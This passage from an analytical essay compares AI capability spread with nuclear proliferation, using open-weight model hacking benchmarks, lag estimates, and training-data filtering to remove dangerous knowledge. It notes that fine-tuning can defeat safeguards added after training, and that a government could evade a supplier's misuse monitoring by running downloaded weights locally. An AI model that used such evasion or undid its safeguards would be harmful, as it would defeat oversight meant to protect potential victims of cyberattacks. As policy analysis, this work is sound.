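The extra training made the model much better at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while an unreleased version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. Moonshot attributed the gain to security material in its general training data and security tasks among its training exercises. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had deliberately taught the model to hack.

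Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights at the end of July and announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, about three months later. This may be the closest thing yet to an observed breakout time for AI. But Moonshot could have begun the work before July, and it has not disclosed how much computation the extra training took. It is also one of the strongest developers in China, so most recipients would need longer.

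A limit on the first stage of training would not have prevented this, because Moonshot's hacking gain came from later training. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to pace AI development partly by "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage, and points out that this measure does not reflect later training.

### How far open-weight models lag

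A country that cannot train or improve a model can still wait for someone else to publish one. Several researchers have measured how long it would have to wait by finding the earliest public closed model that each open-weight model matches. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the research organisation Epoch AI compared general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks models can complete. AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking.

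| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability, on average | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, for GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

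Kimi's lag grew by 29 days in the 29 days after its release because no better open-weight model appeared. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real lag could be longer.

The lag in hacking seems to have shrunk, since AISI measured six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's main evidence is a set of 70 short tasks. It also used simulated networks, including one where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks had no active defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-protected target. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

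If these estimates are right, a supplier that withholds its best hosted model from a country delays that country by a few months, provided that other developers keep publishing their models. AISI values that time because defenders can use the closed model to repair their systems first. But withholding a model is a much weaker barrier than withholding a reprocessing plant. South Korea still has no reprocessing plant fifty years after the United States stopped it from buying one.

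Governments have done little to slow the publication of open weights. Washington considered banning them in 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk do not appear to cover open models. In October China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and restricting tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. If China adopts these controls and applies them to published weights, the lag in hacking could grow again.

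### Whether developers can remove the dangerous part

Before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from two stages of training and kept the general programming material. It wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend what AI can do in hacking. Moonshot was trying to preserve civilian uses while making dangerous ones harder, as low-enriched fuel had done for research reactors.

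The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version trained on everything. The removal cancelled about one-sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). In each task, the model received a short hint and the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, and had three attempts to take control of it. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can use most of that ability immediately, whereas a government with low-enriched reactor fuel would still need an enrichment plant.

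Moonshot's restraint also had little effect on what attackers could get. Moonshot reported that a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, for example by checking old code that nobody reviews. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

Removing hacking ability is hard because it is largely programming ability used for a different purpose. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate, since a model can be useful for most work without having read about pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about pathogens out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the models still resisted learning this material after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million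 tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats. By contrast, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that a few hundred steps of further training can defeat safeguards that developers add after training.

Developers can go further than filtering by actively suppressing a subject during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this on a model with one billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. To learn as much medicine as an unfiltered model, the resulting model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only been filtered.

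These results are promising, but the models were small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the largest of them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also explains that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, so filtering has to happen early. And a government can afford far more retraining than a lone criminal, so having to retrain on twenty times as much text might stop an amateur but only delay a state.

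Anthropic restricted access to a dangerous model instead of removing its hacking ability. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of that ability and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. AISI counts the model's advance among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model.

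This kept most of the benefit for ordinary users while limiting the most dangerous uses, and Anthropic did not have to separate hacking from programming inside the model. But it works only while Anthropic hosts the model and others have not caught up. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 in general ability by the time Moonshot published Kimi's weights, less than five months after Fable 5 came out.

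### Whether access replaces a national programme or helps build one

Sharing useful AI may give a country less reason to develop its own, as CNAS argued, and hosted access lets the supplier watch for misuse. But a government could easily evade that monitoring by using the hosted model for ordinary work and running a downloaded model on its own computers for anything forbidden.

The opposing argument is that access helps a country acquire the means for its own AI programme. Engineers who run a data centre or adapt a foreign model learn much of what they would need to develop a model themselves, and fear of losing access gives their government a motive to pursue one. AISI lists as a benefit of open weights that the provider cannot change or withdraw them, which is what a government with this fear would want.

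The evidence on actual recipients is mostly single cases. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code, although Swiss users could already buy access to foreign models. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. These examples show that access does not always stop recipients from wanting their own models, but neither project was dangerous.

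China's experience shows the limits of refusing access. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, yet Chinese companies still publish models that are only months behind American ones. Smuggling may be part of the reason, since the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. China would probably have built its own AI industry even with unlimited access to American models, so its case cannot show whether sharing would have reduced its effort to build one.

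There seems to be no AI equivalent of Miller's data on countries and years, or even of GAO's small sample of former IAEA fellows. Nobody has shown that foreign access made a government more or less likely to seek a dangerous AI capability, or that foreign-trained AI researchers went on to work on one. Such research would face the same selection effect as the nuclear studies, because governments that want their own AI programmes may also seek the most help. It is also early, since most countries have had access to capable AI models for only about four years, while India exploded its device eighteen years after the Canadian gift.

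AI suppliers can still learn from India, which combined nuclear help from several suppliers. A country could now run Chinese model weights on American chips with staff trained in Europe. Each supplier might reasonably judge its own contribution harmless, so an assessment of breakout potential has to cover everything the recipient has, including what it got from others.
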